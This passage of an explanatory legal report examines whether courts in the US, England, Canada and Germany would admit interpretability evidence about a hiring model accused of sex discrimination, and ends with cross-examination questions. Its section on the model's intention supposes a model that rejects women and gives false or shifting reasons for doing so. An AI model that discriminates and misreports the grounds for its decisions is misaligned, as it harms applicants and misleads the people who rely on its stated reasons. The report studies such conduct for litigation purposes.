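It would also challenge the direction itself. If the expert built the direction from ordinary men's and women's applications, it may partly represent career breaks and part-time work, which are more common among women and which an employer may sometimes lawfully consider. The margin of 9% to 15% accounts for uncertainty from the choice of applications, but not for the possibility that the direction represents something other than sex.

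The objection about fit is fairly weak as long as the expert claims only what she measured, because changing one factor and observing the result is an ordinary way to find out whether that factor matters. The objection about the direction is more serious, but she can test it by building the direction from matched pairs that differ only in sex, then checking that the edited model still answers questions about applicants' experience and career breaks as accurately as before. If its accuracy drops, the edit has removed more than information about sex.

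This opinion is the most likely of the three to be admitted. The expert could say, "I removed a direction that separates men's from women's applications in this model. The recommendation changed on 48 of 400 women's applications, compared with an average of 8 for random edits of the same size. I can't say from this experiment whether sex changed the decision about the plaintiff." The plaintiff's lawyer should offer the name-swap results alongside it. If the two agree, the judge has less reason to doubt the newer method, although the employer may then object that the edit adds nothing.

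In a Frye state, admissibility depends largely on how the judge defines the method. The plaintiff would define it as changing a model's activations, which many researchers do, while the employer would define it as using such changes to investigate actual hiring decisions, which hardly anyone has done.

### The model's steps

If it were reliable, an account of the model's steps would be more useful to the jury. The employer may say that the model rejected the plaintiff for lack of experience, and the steps would contradict this. To argue that the account is reliable, her lawyer can point out that the expert traced the plaintiff's own application, used a published method and confirmed parts of the graph by suppressing features in the original model.

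The employer has stronger responses here than it had to the percentage. It can cite the small network in which 85 different circuits computed the same function, and it can point out that circuit tracing did not reliably help an examiner predict planted decision rules. It can also cite Kumho Tire, which expects experts to be as rigorous in court as they are in their field. The researchers who developed attribution graphs disclosed how few prompts the graphs explained well, so an expert who omits such reservations in court is less rigorous than her field.

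Suppose the expert suppresses the features she associates with long leave, and the probability of an interview rises from 22% to 41%. Suppressing 20 other groups of equally active features changes it by at most 3 percentage points. This is decent evidence that the features she chose lowered the plaintiff's chances, but it doesn't show that the women's college activated them, that they represent leave, or that no other route led to the rejection.

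A judge would probably exclude the full sequence but might admit the single intervention. The expert could say, "Suppressing this group of features on the plaintiff's application raised the probability of an interview from 22% to 41%. The group is also active on most of the texts about parental leave that I tested." She should avoid saying "the model reasoned that" because she hasn't tested the full sequence.

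### Labels written by another model

If a language model wrote the label, the word "leave" needs its own evidentiary foundation, even if a party calls the label a routine product of the software. The reporter's memorandum for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to these rules, collects several rulings on experts who relied on AI and other software tools. These rulings suggest how judges would treat such labels.

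In Jackson v. Nuvasive, a damages expert used two software tools to value eight patents. He couldn't explain how one of them calculated its scores. He understood the other but gave equal weight to each of its inputs, such as the number of inventors, with no reason to think they reflected a patent's worth. The court excluded his testimony. In Matter of Weber, an expert had checked his calculations with Microsoft's Copilot but couldn't remember what he had asked it. When the New York court tested Copilot itself, the same prompt produced a different value each time.

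In Ferlito v. Harbor Freight, by contrast, an engineer had already finished his report on an allegedly defective splitting maul when he asked ChatGPT to confirm his conclusions. The court admitted his opinion because it rested on his own analysis and decades of experience. An interpretability expert's opinion should likewise rest on her own analysis. She can use a machine-written label as a first guess, read the texts that activate the feature, and test the label on new texts chosen to prove it wrong. Texts about holidays and sick leave would be a good test of a label about parental leave. If she adopts the label unchecked and bases a step of her analysis on it, her position is much closer to that of the expert in Jackson.

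The expert should also keep every prompt, every rejected label and the version of the labelling model. According to Scarinci Hollenbeck's *Rule 26 Expert Discovery* (2026), courts read the duty to disclose "facts or data considered" broadly enough to cover an expert's AI prompts and the replies. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes an order requiring such disclosure in Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil, where the magistrate judge treated an expert's prompts as part of her methodology. That order is on hold while the district judge reviews it. In a Texas case over a fatal explosion, an expert for the manufacturer 3M was confronted with about 350 pages of his ChatGPT history, including a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". A request to find features that prove sex discrimination would look similarly biased.

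### The model's intention

The plaintiff has a reason to want the word "intended". One kind of claim under Title VII, disparate treatment, requires proof of a discriminatory motive. Her lawyer could argue that the model represented the applicant's sex, used it against her and gave a false reason, and that people call such conduct intentional. Rule 704 doesn't bar an opinion merely because it addresses the final issue in a civil case. (It does bar experts from saying whether a criminal defendant had the mental state that the crime requires.)

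The employer would first reply that its own motives matter legally, not the model's. A manager who saw audit results showing a bias against women and kept using the model may have acted intentionally, but emails and meeting notes would be better evidence of that than the model's activations. Courts are also reluctant to hear expert testimony about motive. In litigation over the diabetes drug Rezulin, a New York federal judge ruled in 2004 that inferences about intent fall outside the scope of expert testimony because jurors can draw them from the evidence themselves.

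There is also no data to bridge the gap. Even an active feature labeled "excluding women" would prove little, because every prompt in the Karvonen and Marks experiment included an instruction against discrimination, and that instruction may itself activate features for discrimination. A judge would almost certainly exclude this opinion under (a) and (c), and could also exclude it because the word would mislead the jury.

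An expert who has a definite pattern in mind should describe it. Suppose the model rejects a woman's application, giving a missing certificate as the reason. The expert adds the certificate, and the model rejects the application again for a different reason, but it accepts the matching application from a man both times. If this happens in many pairs, the expert can report how often the model replaced one stated reason with another, without examining its activations. The jury can then decide whether the employer knew about the pattern and what it implies about the employer's motives.

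### Partial admission

Instead of admitting or excluding a whole report, a judge can take a middle course, the most useful of which is to limit the testimony. Fox Rothschild describes a patent case in which a medicinal chemist had conceded at his deposition that he was not an expert in genetics, cancer cell biology, clinical trials or cancer treatment. The judge confined him to medicinal chemistry, even though no jury would hear the case. A judge could similarly let a machine-learning researcher testify about activations but not about hiring practice or the meaning of discrimination.

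The judge can also leave some doubts to the jury, but the 2023 amendment to Rule 702 makes clear that the plaintiff must first meet each of the rule's requirements. The judge decides whether the direction represents sex at all. Once the plaintiff has shown that it probably does, the employer can still tell the jury that 400 applications are too few or that another layer gave a smaller effect.

Even if testimony satisfies Rule 702, the judge can exclude it as misleading under Rule 403. The presentation may mislead the jury. A diagram with an arrow from a box marked "woman" to a box marked "reject" makes the mechanism look much more certain than the underlying numbers do. The judge could allow the numbers and exclude the diagram, or require the expert to call the groups of features A and B until she has told the jury how she chose their names. These measures are less necessary when a judge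 sits without a jury.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 707, a proposed federal rule on AI evidence, would apply to AI output that a party offers without an expert witness, so it would not govern any of these three opinions. Rule 702 already governs a testifying expert's reliance on a machine's analysis.

The proposal would matter if no expert testified. Suppose the employer has an automated agent run 10,000 interventions overnight. The agent writes a report concluding that the model did not use sex as a factor, and the employer offers the report through the technician who started the program. Rule 702 does not clearly apply to this report, and Rule 901(b)(9), on authenticating a machine's output, sets a much lower standard. The reporter's memorandum gives the example of United States v. Gafford (2025), in which a woman had mailed an Apple AirTag to her own home and traced it to the defendant's.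 She couldn't explain how the device worked, but a federal appeals court was satisfied because she had described a successful test. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, has also argued that current rules let in AI evidence without a human expert.

The rule might also cover the hiring model's written reasons if the employer offered them as the true explanation for a rejection. It shouldn't cover the model's recommendation, which is the act in dispute rather than an opinion about it.

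The judiciary took comments on the proposal until 16 February 2026. The reporter, Daniel Capra, counted 59, of which 3 supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many commenters thought the phrase "machine-generated evidence" was too broad. Capra expected courts to apply it only to machine data that "approximates or replicates human thinking", but AAJ (2026), a trial lawyers' association, was less confident that courts would do so consistently.

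On 7 May the committee decided not to advance the rule. Furman sets out a revised draft that uses the term "artificial intelligence" and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, other proof such as convincing validation tests would be enough. Under the draft note, judges would ask whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, what records the system keeps and whether others can reproduce its output. The employer's overnight report would probably not meet these criteria today.

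The Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure (2026), which supervises the drafting committees, met in June, and its September report lists proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 only as a matter under continued consideration. The Judicial Conference's August *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026) does not include the rule. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the rule's earliest possible effective date more than three years away.

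The committee then heard from outside specialists in Boston on 15 October. The meeting was meant to establish whether the rule was necessary and how to make it workable, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that panellists struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. By 3 November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. An interpretability expert should therefore prepare for Rule 702 as it stands.

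### England and Wales, Canada and Germany

A hiring claim in England and Wales would normally go to an employment tribunal, which doesn't have to follow the courts' rules on admissibility. The tribunal would ask whether it reasonably needs an expert, and might prefer one instructed by both sides. In the ordinary civil courts, judges also consider whether a reliable body of knowledge supports the evidence, following the Supreme Court's decision in the Scottish case Kennedy v Cordia (2016). But they almost always decide civil cases without a jury, so they have less reason to exclude weak evidence in advance. A judge there is therefore more likely than one in the United States to hear an account of the model's steps, though they may give it little weight.

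English discrimination law also changes what the evidence has to prove. Under the Equality Act 2010, if the facts would allow a tribunal to find discrimination in the absence of another explanation, the employer loses unless it proves that it did not discriminate. The 12% result might be enough to shift the burden of proof to the employer, especially if name swaps support it, and the employer might then need its own expert on the model's internals. Direct discrimination doesn't require a hostile motive, so an opinion about the model's intention would be unnecessary as well as unreliable. In James v Eastleigh Borough Council (1990), a well-meaning council lost because it let people of pension age swim free when that age was 60 for women and 65 for men.

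Canada has a stricter requirement, set out in R v Mohan (1994), that expert evidence be necessary, not merely helpful. The employer could therefore argue that name swaps make the edit unnecessary. Canadian courts also examine novel science closely. In R v J-LJ (2000), the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of testimony from a psychiatrist who had relied partly on a laboratory test of sexual arousal to suggest that the accused was unlikely to have committed the offence. Doctors used the test in treatment, but that did not make it reliable enough for this purpose. Interpretability tools would face the same objection because researchers mostly use them to study and debug models.

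Ontario may soon add rules on AI output in expert reports. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) says a party may have to name the AI system, explain how its developer trained it, and provide the prompts and evidence that the system is valid. If a party fails to disclose its use of AI, the court would presume the evidence inadmissible. The proposal is with the province's attorney general and its final wording is not yet public, but it seems likely to cover machine-written feature labels.

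In Germany, the court chooses the expert and frames the question. A report the plaintiff commissions counts as part of her submissions, although the judge must deal with serious contradictions between it and the court's expert. The judge weighs all the evidence freely, without a separate hearing like the one under Daubert. The plaintiff's greatest risk is that the court appoints a general software expert who has never worked with activations, or asks only whether the program worked as designed. She should use her own report to propose a precise question, such as how often the recommendation changes with the applicant's apparent sex. As in England, evidence that suggests discrimination shifts the burden of proof to the employer, and she doesn't have to prove intent.

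### Questions for cross-examination

The opposing lawyer should ask most of these questions at the deposition, because the answers can support a motion to exclude or limit the testimony before trial. The same questions apply equally to an employer's expert who says he found no sign that sex influenced the model's decisions.

1. "Did you examine the weights, prompt and settings that produced this decision?" A compressed copy or a missing instruction gives different activations.
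2. "How many layers, directions and edit sizes did you try?" An expert who tries enough of them will find a favourable result by chance, much as Semrau passed a repeated brain scan.
3. "What happened when you made random edits of the same size?" Some edits make a model more lenient towards everyone.
4. "What else does your direction represent?" Averages for men and women can differ in career breaks, occupation and age.
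5. "Would your probe have worked on a network with random weights?" On some tasks, probes do nearly as well on networks that have learned nothing.
6. "How often has your method been wrong on a model with a known mechanism?" Nobody has measured this for a leading commercial model, and results on small ones are mixed.
7. "Can you rule out a different circuit that fits just as well?" Several incompatible explanations can reproduce the same behaviour.
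8. "What does your graph leave out?" Attribution graphs don't explain attention, and their error nodes and pruning hide part of the computation.
9. "Who wrote this label, and how many did you reject?" A label can be too broad, and choosing the best of 20 makes it look more reliable than it is.
10. "Does your percentage tell us why the model rejected this applicant?" An average over 400 applications can't identify the individuals whom the bias affected.
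11. "Could you have learned the same thing by changing the name?" Ordinary questioning and prompt edits have often matched or beaten internal tools.
12. "What result would have changed your mind, and did you write it down beforehand?" Without a prediction that could have failed, an expert can fit a story to almost any set of activations.
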